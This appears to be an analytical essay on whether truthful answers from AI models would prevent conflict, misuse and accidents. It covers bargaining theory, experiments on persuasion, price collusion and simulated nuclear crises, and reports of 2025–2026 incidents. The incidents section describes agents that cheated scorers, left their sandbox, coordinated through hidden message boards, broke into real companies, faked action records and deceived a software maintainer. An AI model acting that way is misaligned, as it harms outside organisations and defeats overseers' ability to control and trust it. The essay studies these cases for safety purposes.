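Shared knowledge doesn't prevent conflict when the cause is that one side can't commit to keeping an agreement. Suppose two sides dispute a prize that yields 1 per period for 11 periods. Each side loses 1 if they go to war, and the winner takes all of the prize's remaining yield. The weaker side's chance of winning is 0.4 now, but it will fall to 0.1 from the next period on because its rival is about to finish a more powerful AI system. Both sides know all of this.

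The weaker side expects 0.4 × 11 − 1 = 3.4 from fighting now. Waiting would give it at most 1, all of it in the current period. A war in the next period would be worth 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to it, so its rival could then take the whole prize without provoking a fight. The weaker side therefore attacks now.

Both sides would do better than war if they divided each period's yield, with 0.4 going to the weaker side and 0.6 to the stronger. They would receive 4.4 and 6.6 in total, while war now would give them only 3.4 and 5.6. The stronger side would therefore sincerely like to promise this split. But after one period, keeping the promise would be worth 6 to it, while a war would be worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8. An honest model asked whether its side would keep the promise would have to answer "probably not".

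The calculation so far lets the stronger side dictate terms later. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, offers a more general test, which asks for the most that the stronger side could credibly promise. Since it can secure 8 of the remaining 10 by fighting, it can't credibly promise to leave its rival more than 2. Waiting is then worth at most 1 + 2 = 3, which is still less than 3.4. Without discounting, Powell's condition for war in this example is

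M_S(next) − M_S(now) > B − [M_S(now) + M_W(now)],

where M_S and M_W are what the stronger and weaker sides can secure by fighting, and B is everything there is to divide. The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side is what peace would save. Here the shift is 8 − 5.6 = 2.4 and the saving is 11 − 9 = 2, so the sides fight.

Truthful answers could start this war. If the weaker side wrongly believed that its chance of winning would stay at 0.4, it would accept 0.4 a period. An honest forecast from its own model that this chance would fall would give it a reason to attack at once. Powell describes a partly similar pattern in the 1930s, when Britain made concessions while it was unsure of Hitler's aims and became more willing to fight as it became more certain of them.

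*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's argument to states racing to build superintelligence. It claims that private information and, to a greater extent, commitment problems contribute to a significant risk of pre-emptive war. This seems plausible if superintelligence would shift power as quickly as its builders expect. In Fearon's account, the declining side attacks because it fears the peace terms it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't fear invasion.

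The stronger side has a good reason to slow the shift, because it would also lose from the war. In the worked example, if the weaker side's later chance of winning were at least 0.14 instead of 0.1, the most generous credible promise would keep the peace. Fearon notes that when European powers gained territory, they sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains. A leading AI power might similarly share computing capacity or hold back the new system.

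Honest elicitation could help enforce a promise to hold back if the weaker side could regularly question its rival's models. That side would have to learn of a breach while its chance of winning was still 0.4 and its threat to fight was still credible, because a truthful report one period later would be useless.

### First strikes and prizes that nobody can split

A large advantage to striking first can also prevent a peaceful deal. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. In the $100 example, if whichever side attacks first wins 75% of the time and fighting costs $20, attacking is worth $75 − $20 = $55. Each side then needs at least $55 to leave the other alone, and $100 isn't enough for both. Fearon doubts that this logic often makes peace impossible by itself, since European states had lived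 at peace with the same weapons before July 1914. He thinks it more often narrows the range of deals both sides would accept, which makes other problems worse.

An AI-run cyberattack that disabled a rival's data centres might give the attacker a large advantage. Letting a rival question a country's model could then be dangerous, because truthful answers about the country's defences would also help an attacker choose targets.

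Disputes over prizes that can't be split, such as a throne or a holy site, are also commitment problems. Fearon accepted that such prizes could in principle make war rational, though he found this explanation less compelling than the others. Powell replied that two sides could always avoid the losses of fighting by holding a lottery that gave each the same chance of winning as a war would. Clifton's 2020 agenda describes a hypothetical war simulator that both sides trust. If the prize is worth d and the simulator gives one side a probability p of winning, that side expects pd from the lottery and pd − c from a war, where c is the value it loses by fighting. Honest models could help the sides agree on p, but they wouldn't bind the loser of the lottery to accept the result, so it could still start a real war.

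### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three types of failure through which groups of AI systems can do harm. In miscoordination, agents with compatible goals interfere with each other. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to reach a bargain. In collusion, agents cooperate when people need them not to.

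Truthful reports would probably be most useful for exposing collusion. *Colosseum* (2026), a paper on auditing collusion among AI agents that are supposed to cooperate, cites research on models that hide messages to one another inside ordinary text. An overseer could ask the agents a clear question about what such a message meant, and one honest answer would be enough to reveal the arrangement. That helps only if the overseer objects to the collusion, and the operator may be profiting from it.

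Hammond and colleagues' case studies include algorithmic collusion among German petrol stations, which would be harder to detect by asking the programs involved. Two pricing programs may separately learn that undercutting each other isn't profitable. Neither has made an agreement, so each could honestly deny colluding while motorists paid more. A regulator would do better to ask how each program would respond if the other cut its price, assuming such software could answer questions at all.

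AI systems can miscoordinate even when none of them lies. Two delivery drones can each report their routes truthfully to their own companies and still collide because neither company told the other its drone's route. Sharing the reports would prevent many such accidents, and the companies would usually have little reason to refuse.

Clifton uses "miscoordination" more broadly, to include cases where rivals commit to incompatible demands. The 2020 agenda illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. If neither swerves, both get −10. In the equilibrium where both drivers choose at random, each keeps going 10% of the time, so they crash in 1% of games, even though both know the payoffs exactly and neither has deceived the other.

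More transparency can help or hurt. In the game of chicken, a driver can win by visibly throwing away the steering wheel, but Clifton notes that a driver has little reason to do this if the other can't see it. Such a commitment would be easier to prove if AI systems answered honestly. A government might order its AI to carry out a threat automatically and invite its rival to question the system about it. If the rival had already done the same, both systems would truthfully report that they were about to carry out their threats.

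### Could AI systems keep their promises?

AI systems may be able to avoid these conflicts by binding themselves in ways that people cannot. A program does what its code specifies, while a government can break a treaty. Clifton describes a program by the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz that plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. It reads the other player's program, cooperates if the two are identical and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, both cooperate, and neither gains by switching to another program. More ambitiously, two AI systems could jointly build a successor whose goal is to carry out their treaty.

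Either arrangement would prevent the war in the worked example if it could guarantee the weaker side 0.4 a period. Honest answers would make the guarantee more convincing, because the weaker side could ask the successor what it intends to do after power shifts.

A treaty that relies on a successor system works only if the stronger side cannot alter that system's goals. An honest model can truthfully report that it intends to keep the treaty, but its operators can retrain it the following week. Corrigibility therefore makes a system's promises less credible, yet a treaty system that nobody could correct would carry the same danger as permanent refusals. The two sides could require joint consent for any change, but they would still need a way to stop the stronger side from seizing the hardware.

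*Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the commitment devices that AI systems might use and finds practical problems with them. Clifton adds that AI systems may be able to start a destructive conflict before they can inspect a rival system or design a trustworthy successor. A side that takes time to build a more transparent system may also fall behind. Even very advanced systems might be too complex to verify if the only way to learn how willing one is to fight is to run computationally demanding simulations of its behavior.

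Making commitments somewhat more credible could make matters worse, because threats also become more credible, and a party that would not have made a threat before may decide that one is worth making. More credible commitments also don't by themselves make rival demands compatible. Clifton suggests committing in layers, so that if two demands clash, both systems automatically move to another round of bargaining. In the 2020 agenda, an agent can also commit to carry out a threat only if its rival refuses a particular split. This avoids a clash if both sides calculate a fair split in the same way, but may fail if they use different methods or estimate the payoffs differently.

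*CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* covers a related idea, in which the parties agree beforehand to limit the damage if bargaining fails. It cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues in which each agent chooses to use such an agreement and none ends up worse off than if it had fully conceded to the others' demands. The result depends on assumptions that the agenda aims to relax or understand better.

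These proposals assume that each side dislikes conflict. A system that wanted its rival to suffer would count some of the damage as a benefit, so it would prefer fewer deals to war. Clifton warns that training could produce such preferences by accident, for instance if developers select the agents that score best relative to their opponents, since harming an opponent then helps as much as improving one's own score. Honest answers would be useful here even without a rival's participation, because a developer could ask its own model whether it would accept a loss to hurt someone else and, if it said yes, retrain it before it negotiated with anybody.

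## Experiments on misuse and on groups of AI systems

The models of racing and bargaining rest on assumptions about how people and AI systems behave. Experiments can test some of these assumptions, either by giving people AI help with a risky task or by making AI systems compete and recording what they do. The experimenters did not use any method to elicit honest answers, so one can only infer from how each result came about what truthful answers would have changed.

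### Novices in a laboratory

AI models outperform experts on some written biology tests, which has raised fears that they could help amateurs make biological weapons. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether those scores carry over to a real laboratory. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

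The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five without it (6.6%).

So few people succeeded that this null result doesn't rule out a real benefit from AI. The researchers had planned the trial expecting about 19% of people to finish without AI and 40% with it. At the completion rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. The trial does show that AI help wasn't enough for most novices, since 73 of the 77 who had it still failed.

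Other results from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have lowered that chance somewhat or more than doubled it. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of people reached the step with AI than without it. On one task, people with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

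The models made many mistakes on the task that depended most on technical design, and novices are poorly equipped to notice such mistakes. People who used AI more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check this. Participants with and without AI both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

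Honest answers would have corrected the mistakes only if the models knew better. Otherwise an honest model would have said it was unsure, which might still have saved a novice some effort. So if honest answers had changed this result at all, they would probably have led to more successes. They would also help people who run such trials, because they could ask a model whether it had held back anything it knew.

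Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. They supplied a working laboratory and the materials, and participants didn't have to join the separate tasks into one project, so a real attacker would face obstacles that the trial left out. But a real attacker might have scientific training, which makes it easier to ask a model good questions and reject bad answers. The participants used models from the summer of 2025, so the trial provides little evidence about what later models could add.

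### Persuading strangers

Misusing AI to persuade people requires no laboratory, and in text conversations AI is already more persuasive than trained people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI without being told which, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

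| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid research time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still did better on every topic. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person.

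Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It averaged 294 words a reply, almost instantly, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Forty-three debaters came back for two days of coaching, practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. But when the researchers limited the AI to replies about as short and slow as the debaters' own, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

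In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for years, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and Claude raised it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. A campaign would therefore have to reach people shortly before a vote or keep talking to them. It would also have to hold their attention, since the opinion conversations typically lasted 14 minutes and the participants were paid. The results also depend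 on the models' instructions. The researchers told them to persuade by giving information, a strategy that earlier work had found most effective.

An AI persuader that answers its operator honestly can still be used to mislead other people. Suppose a campaign asks its model which claims in yesterday's messages were false and whether voters noticed. An honest model would list the false claims and might add that hardly anyone noticed, which would help a campaign that meant to repeat them. The experiments suggest that the model would often be right that few people noticed. Participants' sense that their partner had lied had almost no relation to how many of the partner's claims were false. The total number of checkable claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did.

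A stricter rule, under which models never told anyone a falsehood, would protect audiences better. It wouldn't stop one-sided persuasion, because accurate claims were about as persuasive as inaccurate ones and a campaign could use only the true facts that favoured its side. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) varied sincerity directly and found that models were more persuasive when they argued for positions they already favoured than when they argued against them. A campaign might therefore be slightly weaker if its model didn't share its views, but it could choose a different model or retrain the one it had.

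Hackenburg and colleagues point out that persuasive AI could also give power to the companies that supply it, even if every campaign had equal access to it, because the companies decide which positions their models will argue for. Users might not know what a company has decided, but honest answers from its model could reveal this if someone outside the company could ask.

### High prices without an agreement

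In the persuasion experiments, the models did what their operators asked, but the pricing experiments show that groups of AI systems can harm outsiders even when nobody asks them to.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, simulated a market in which two sellers each used a language model to set prices. They told each model to maximise long-term profit, but didn't suggest that it cooperate with its rival or avoid price wars. The models could not exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was a computer. The models still settled quickly on prices well above the competitive level.

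This can happen without deceit. Suppose two sellers each pay $10 for a product, and 100 customers a day will pay up to $20 for it, always buying from the cheaper seller. If both charge $20, they share the customers and earn $500 a day each. A seller who cuts the price to $19 earns $900 that day. But if the rival cuts its price to $10 the next day, neither can make a profit, and after two days the first seller has earned $900 instead of the $1,000 it would have made by staying at $20. Each seller can work this out separately and describe its reasoning truthfully, while customers pay twice what the product costs the sellers.

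Reasoning about price wars seems to have influenced the models' prices. Fish and colleagues rewound some simulations and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars, and the model then set substantially higher prices. The prompt's wording also affected the results. When the prompt repeated the instruction to focus on long-term profit, profits came close to those of a monopoly. When it mentioned that a lower price could increase sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level. A 2026 revision of the paper reports that the main result also holds for GPT-5.2.

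*Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that models divided up the market when they chose how much of several products to sell instead of setting prices.

How a company sets up its model can matter as much as the wording of the prompt. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer, which normally pushes prices close to cost. They first tested seven conventional learning algorithms in all 28 pairings, running each pairing ten times. Prices ended near the competitive level in 25 of them. Language models that saw their rival's full price history and set a new price every round kept prices high. But prices moved towards the competitive level when both models saw only summaries of past results and revised their pricing plans every 25 or 50 rounds. In some mixed set-ups,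 one model held its price high while the other repeatedly undercut it, and both prices stayed above cost.

Truthful answers to the sellers would not have changed any of this, because the sellers were making money. As with the German petrol stations, an inspector would find no agreement, although a language model could at least explain that it had kept its price up because it expected retaliation.

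Sellers may also come under pressure to put questions to their own models. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who told a conference that "'The model did it' is not compliance." If models answered honestly, sellers would find it harder to plead ignorance. But the answers might not identify the cause of high prices, because a model that has worked with only one set-up may lack evidence that another would have led to lower prices.

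### Using up a shared resource

Customers would be better off if the sellers cooperated less, but in shared-resource games the players themselves need to cooperate, and AI systems often fail to. Each system decides how much to take from a renewable resource, such as a stock of fish. If they take too much, the resource collapses and everyone loses.

*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) reviews recent experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably lead to cooperation, and in which capable models failed to coordinate even when doing so would have had no downside for them.

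An older game, introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), tested models with and without communication. The best survival rate was below 54%. Without communication, the models overused the resource by 22%. The paper suggests that they failed because they couldn't work out the long-term effects of taking too much. When each model was asked to consider what would happen if everyone acted as it planned to, the resource lasted four months longer in the game.

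If poor foresight was the main cause, honest elicitation would have helped little, since a model can't honestly warn of a collapse it doesn't expect. Honest elicitation could make communication more useful, because models could believe each other's promises to take less. But some models might truthfully announce that they intended to take more, which would give the others less reason to hold back.

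### Simulated nuclear crises

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closer to testing honesty between rivals. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of opposing nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the rival's next move. They then chose a public signal of what they intended to do and a private action, which could differ from the signal.

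Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and in the other two cases models had chosen something less extreme, which the simulation escalated at random, as it sometimes did to imitate accidents. Eight of the options involved giving something up, from a minimal concession to complete surrender, and no model chose any of them, even when it was losing.

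Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled about three-quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake, and 84% of its low-level actions matched its signals. Once a crisis became more serious, it usually went further than it had announced. Yet in the private reasoning that Payne collected, the models often openly described their plans to mislead. If that reasoning was accurate, such a model would be honest with the government that used it while deceiving that government's rival. Honest elicitation would let the government check the reasoning, but the deception would stop only if the government objected.

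Truthful answers between the rivals might have prevented some of the escalation. In one game, GPT-5.2 repeatedly did less than it had signalled, then launched a large nuclear attack that Gemini had not predicted. Honesty would more clearly have helped with accidents, which occurred in 86% of games. Only the side responsible knew that an escalation was accidental, and a report that its rival could trust would have cleared up the misunderstanding.

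A model could be at a disadvantage if it is honest and its opponents are not. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 mostly signalled restraint and then acted with restraint. Its opponents learned that they could escalate safely, and it lost all four of its games against other models.

Payne also argues that credibility on both sides can speed up a conflict. The evidence is thin, because it comes from three games in which a model played against a copy of itself. Two copies of Claude, each highly credible to the other, reached nuclear use by the fourth turn. But two copies of GPT-5.2, also highly credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling. This suggests that what the models were willing to do mattered more than whether their rivals believed them. A more direct test would let each model ask its rival a question before every move and guarantee a true answer.

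Deadlines seem to have had a large effect. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won six of its eight games with a deadline, and its median peak escalation rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale that ends at 1,000. The deadlines were part of particular scenarios, so Payne can't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the scenario. In every game about a shift in power, models reasoned that they should act before the balance changed. This is the commitment problem that Fearon and Powell described, and honesty alone doesn't solve it.

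A much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), found far less nuclear use. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers. The models recommended threatening to use them in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

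Part of the difference comes from what the two studies count. Jensen and colleagues count single answers, while Payne counts games that last about 16 turns on average. If a model used nuclear weapons in 2% of its decisions, and each decision was independent, it would use them at least once in about 28% of 16-turn games. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, used them in 64% of its games, so the difference in counting can't explain the whole gap. Payne's models were also trying to beat a rival that responded to their moves, whereas the models in the larger study gave a single piece of advice.

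That advice was unstable. Jensen and colleagues asked models the same crisis questions five times, with the options in a different order each time, and all five of a model's answers agreed for only 43% of questions. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States, though some differences between countries may reflect their real nuclear policies. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate of such answers for three models, by up to 8.3 percentage points. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English.

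These questions have no agreed correct answer, so honest elicitation could not reveal the best course of action, only how firm the advice was. An official who asked whether the model would repeat its recommendation if asked again might learn that it probably wouldn't, and could then give the advice less weight.

### Institutions and long periods

The experiments leave out much of what would help or stop someone in practice. Participants in the biology trial did not have to obtain materials without attracting attention. The AI persuaders faced no rival campaign using its own AI. In the crisis games, one model made every decision for its country, so no general or cabinet minister could refuse an order.

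These experiments provide almost no evidence about gradual disempowerment, which would work through wages, taxes, elections and culture over many years. The biology trial lasted eight weeks, and the crisis games ended after at most 40 turns. Some of the simulated markets ran for ten million rounds, but their sellers only set prices. The pricing games do illustrate one part of the argument, that AI systems serving their owners can leave everyone else worse off without lying to anybody. But the customers in those games can't vote for a new competition law or start their own companies, so the games can't show whether people would lose the ability to respond.

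A more relevant experiment might have a city introduce AI into departments in random order and measure how often residents get a decision changed. The researchers would need to follow the departments for years, including after experienced staff had left. They would also need some departments to remain without AI throughout, which the city might not accept if the departments using AI were cheaper to run.

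## Real incidents, sorted by whether a truthful answer would have stopped them

Real incidents involve the obstacles and institutions that experiments leave out. The best-documented AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 are actual or attempted break-ins to computer systems. State-sponsored hackers directed one. In the others, companies or a government institute were testing how well AI models could hack, and the models targeted real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. Whether truthful answers would have prevented the harm depends on who could question the model, whether the question was clear, and whether anyone would have acted on the answer.

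### Spies who lied to the model

In September 2025 Anthropic found that hackers were using its Claude models to try to break into technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company calls GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations and got into a handful. People chose the targets and approved the important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to attack and deciding which data to take. Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in between.

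The attackers using Claude wanted to cause harm, so truthful answers would not have stopped them and might have helped them. Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes made things up, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The attackers therefore had to check everything it reported, which Anthropic describes as an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. If Claude internally represented that a password had failed, a method for getting honest answers from it would have removed part of that obstacle.

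Anthropic could also have asked Claude whether this customer was breaking into other people's systems, but the attackers had made that hard to answer. They posed as security testers and used software that split each attack into small tasks, so a copy of Claude that saw only one task might honestly have missed the crime.

A model that could read all of the group's requests together would have had much better evidence. It would have seen thousands of requests targeting many unrelated organisations, and instructions to sort stolen data by its intelligence value, which security testers have little reason to do. Anthropic would also have acted on a clear answer, since it banned the group's accounts as it found them and notified victims. So truthful answers might have exposed the campaign earlier, but only if Anthropic had asked a model that had seen most of the requests.

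### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had launched the agents to test its models on a set of 898 hacking exercises. No human directed the attack, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what the agents had done and why. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings.

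OpenAI had meant the agents to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared software service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had exercises that were impossible to solve as intended. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating, but they expected an automated scorer to check their methods. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check methods, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

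The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One described it in its reasoning as "arguably unauthorized". Another stopped over a similar concern, then resumed when a fellow agent posted "GO". Others refused to take part. OpenAI could therefore have asked clear questions, such as whether an agent had contacted other agents or entered a system outside the exercise. One honest answer would have revealed the whole arrangement. The first message on the main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July and the break-in began on 11 July, so OpenAI had more than two days to ask.

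But OpenAI could have found this out without a new elicitation method, because the agents described their plans openly in their chains of thought. Greenblatt writes that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. OpenAI already had monitors that read such reasoning but had not run them on these tests. It estimates that the monitoring system it was using by late August would have alerted its security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because by then OpenAI had studied the incident closely and knew what to look for.

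OpenAI also missed or failed to act on several warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May an internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and noticed that agents had reached the internet. When the agents' activity caused an outage in early July, the leaders who handled it did not understand the significance of the messages. Their staff repaired the service, which happened to erase the board, and restarted the tests. This could happen without anyone at OpenAI wanting the attack. To prevent an incident, a truthful answer has to reach somebody who understands it and has the authority to stop the work.

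Honest elicitation would have been most useful to the investigators. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it lied to them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also faked some of the recorded results of their own actions, although the fakes the investigators saw were small and obvious tests. A method that read the analysing model's internal state would have let them trust the model not to mislead them, though the model could still have made mistakes. The method couldn't have helped them question the main model behind the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model.

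### Tests that reached real people and companies

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had mistakenly told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

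In four separate runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data. It eventually recognised in every run that the system was real, but this never made it stop. If someone had asked at that point whether the target was real, an honest answer would have been correct and useful.

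An honest answer from Claude Mythos 5 might have been wrong. It uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry, where it stayed available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Early in the run, Mythos 5 had reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be a real attack. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems around it gave the year as 2026. If anyone had asked whether it was attacking a real organisation, it could honestly have said no. Asking what it was about to upload, and where, would have been more useful. The answer would have described a public registry that the test was never supposed to reach, so the testers would have known that something was wrong.

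An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later worked out that the target was real and stopped unprompted. Until then, it too would honestly have described the exercise as harmless. Anthropic sees a possible trend towards better behaviour in its newer models, but cautions that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison.

Only Anthropic and Irregular could have questioned these models while they worked, and neither knew there was anything to ask about. The earliest incidents date from April, but Anthropic didn't start its review until 23 July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day, once it saw runs in which Claude might have reached the internet. This suggests it would have acted on an honest answer in April.

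AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, had a similar incident a few days later. In 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test across several models, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access. Scientific American reports that Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In some, agents sent malicious files to real people. In another, an agent tried to get a software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI considered this attempt the clearest example it had seen of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour towards a real person by an agent that nobody had specifically told to deceive. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the agents' attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

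AISI met all the conditions under which a truthful answer helps. It ran the agents, could have asked them whether they had contacted anybody outside the exercise, and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. But it discovered the incident through unusual data transfers, after the agents had been active for up to three days. Regular honest reports from the agents could have prevented some of their later actions.

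| Incident | Who wanted the harm | Who could have questioned the model | What truthful answers might have changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | The hackers directing Claude | The hackers and Anthropic | Earlier detection, if Anthropic asked a model that could see most of the requests |
| Hugging Face | Nobody | OpenAI | Prevented the attack, if the answer reached someone able to stop the tests |
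| Claude Opus 4.7 | Nobody | Anthropic and Irregular | Stopped attacks that were under way |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Nobody | Anthropic and Irregular | Prevented the upload, but only in reply to a well-chosen question |
| Anthropic's research model | Nobody | Anthropic and Irregular | Probably little, unless someone asked which systems it was scanning |
| AISI's tests | Nobody | AISI | Prevented some of the later actions |

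### What the sorting implies

In most of these cases nobody had ordered the harm, and the people running the models would have wanted to know about it. These cases count against the view that most of the danger already comes from risks that would remain if models answered honestly. If misuse already made up nearly all of the danger, we would expect hostile people to be behind most of the striking incidents, but they were behind only one of these.

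This is fairly weak evidence, because the 2026 cases are few and all come from one unusual activity, in which testers told models to hack something and switched off safeguards that normally apply to customers' requests. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in these exercises could fall more than 100-fold when it used ChatGPT's normal instructions and surrounding software. Ordinary use may therefore cause far fewer accidents of this kind, but people who want to do harm will still look for ways around the safeguards.

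How to classify the Hugging Face case also depends on what "solved" means. OpenAI had a useful way to monitor its agents but left it off for these tests. If "solved" means only that a method for honest elicitation exists, a developer could leave that off too, and the attack would count as a remaining risk. If it means that every leading developer uses the method on every test, the attack would probably count as a risk that honest elicitation removes. OpenAI hasn't blamed competition for the monitoring gap, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to assess its safeguards, so the case provides little evidence about whether racing caused the gap.

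Honest elicitation should also be judged only by what it adds to simpler precautions. A correct internet setting would have prevented Anthropic's incidents, and the monitors OpenAI already had would probably have exposed the Hugging Face attack in time. An elicitation method would add more if later models wrote chains of thought that revealed less, or if agents acted on their interest in faking transcripts to deceive the people overseeing them.

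### How many incidents are intentional

Developers' reports on misuse leave out accidents, so they can't be used to compare how common the two are. They do show that GTG-1002 was not an isolated case. Malpedia, an online library about malicious software, lists 37 group codes of the same type beside Anthropic's *Countering misuse of AI: September 2026*. A code shows that Anthropic was tracking a group, but not how much damage the group did or whether AI made much difference.

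The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reported harms, including accidents. Software has sorted 988 of its incidents by cause and intent, classing 416 (42%) as intentional, 560 (57%) as unintentional and 12 as neither. The software also had to assign each incident one main cause. It labeled 699 (71%) as caused mainly by AI, 281 (28%) by people and 8 by something else.

These totals don't show how many incidents were both intentional and mainly caused by people. At most 281 were, so counting only those gives a share of no more than 28%. At least 135 of the 416 intentional incidents were therefore mainly caused by AI or something else. Many of these were probably frauds and fakes, in which a person deliberately used an AI system to produce harmful material. Counting all 416 as people's intentional acts is probably closer to the ordinary meaning of "misuse", and it raises the share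 to about 42%.

Most of the misuse in the database is far less serious than a catastrophe. The software classified 283 incidents under malicious actors and misuse. Of these, 193 involved fraud, scams or targeted manipulation, 84 involved disinformation, surveillance or influence campaigns, and six involved cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm.

The 57% of incidents that were unintentional is also not a reliable estimate of the share that honest elicitation would prevent. The software attributed 253 incidents, about a quarter of the total, to AI that was not capable or reliable enough for its task. Most of these were presumably accidents, and a system that misreads a road sign may contain no information about its error that a truthful answer could reveal.

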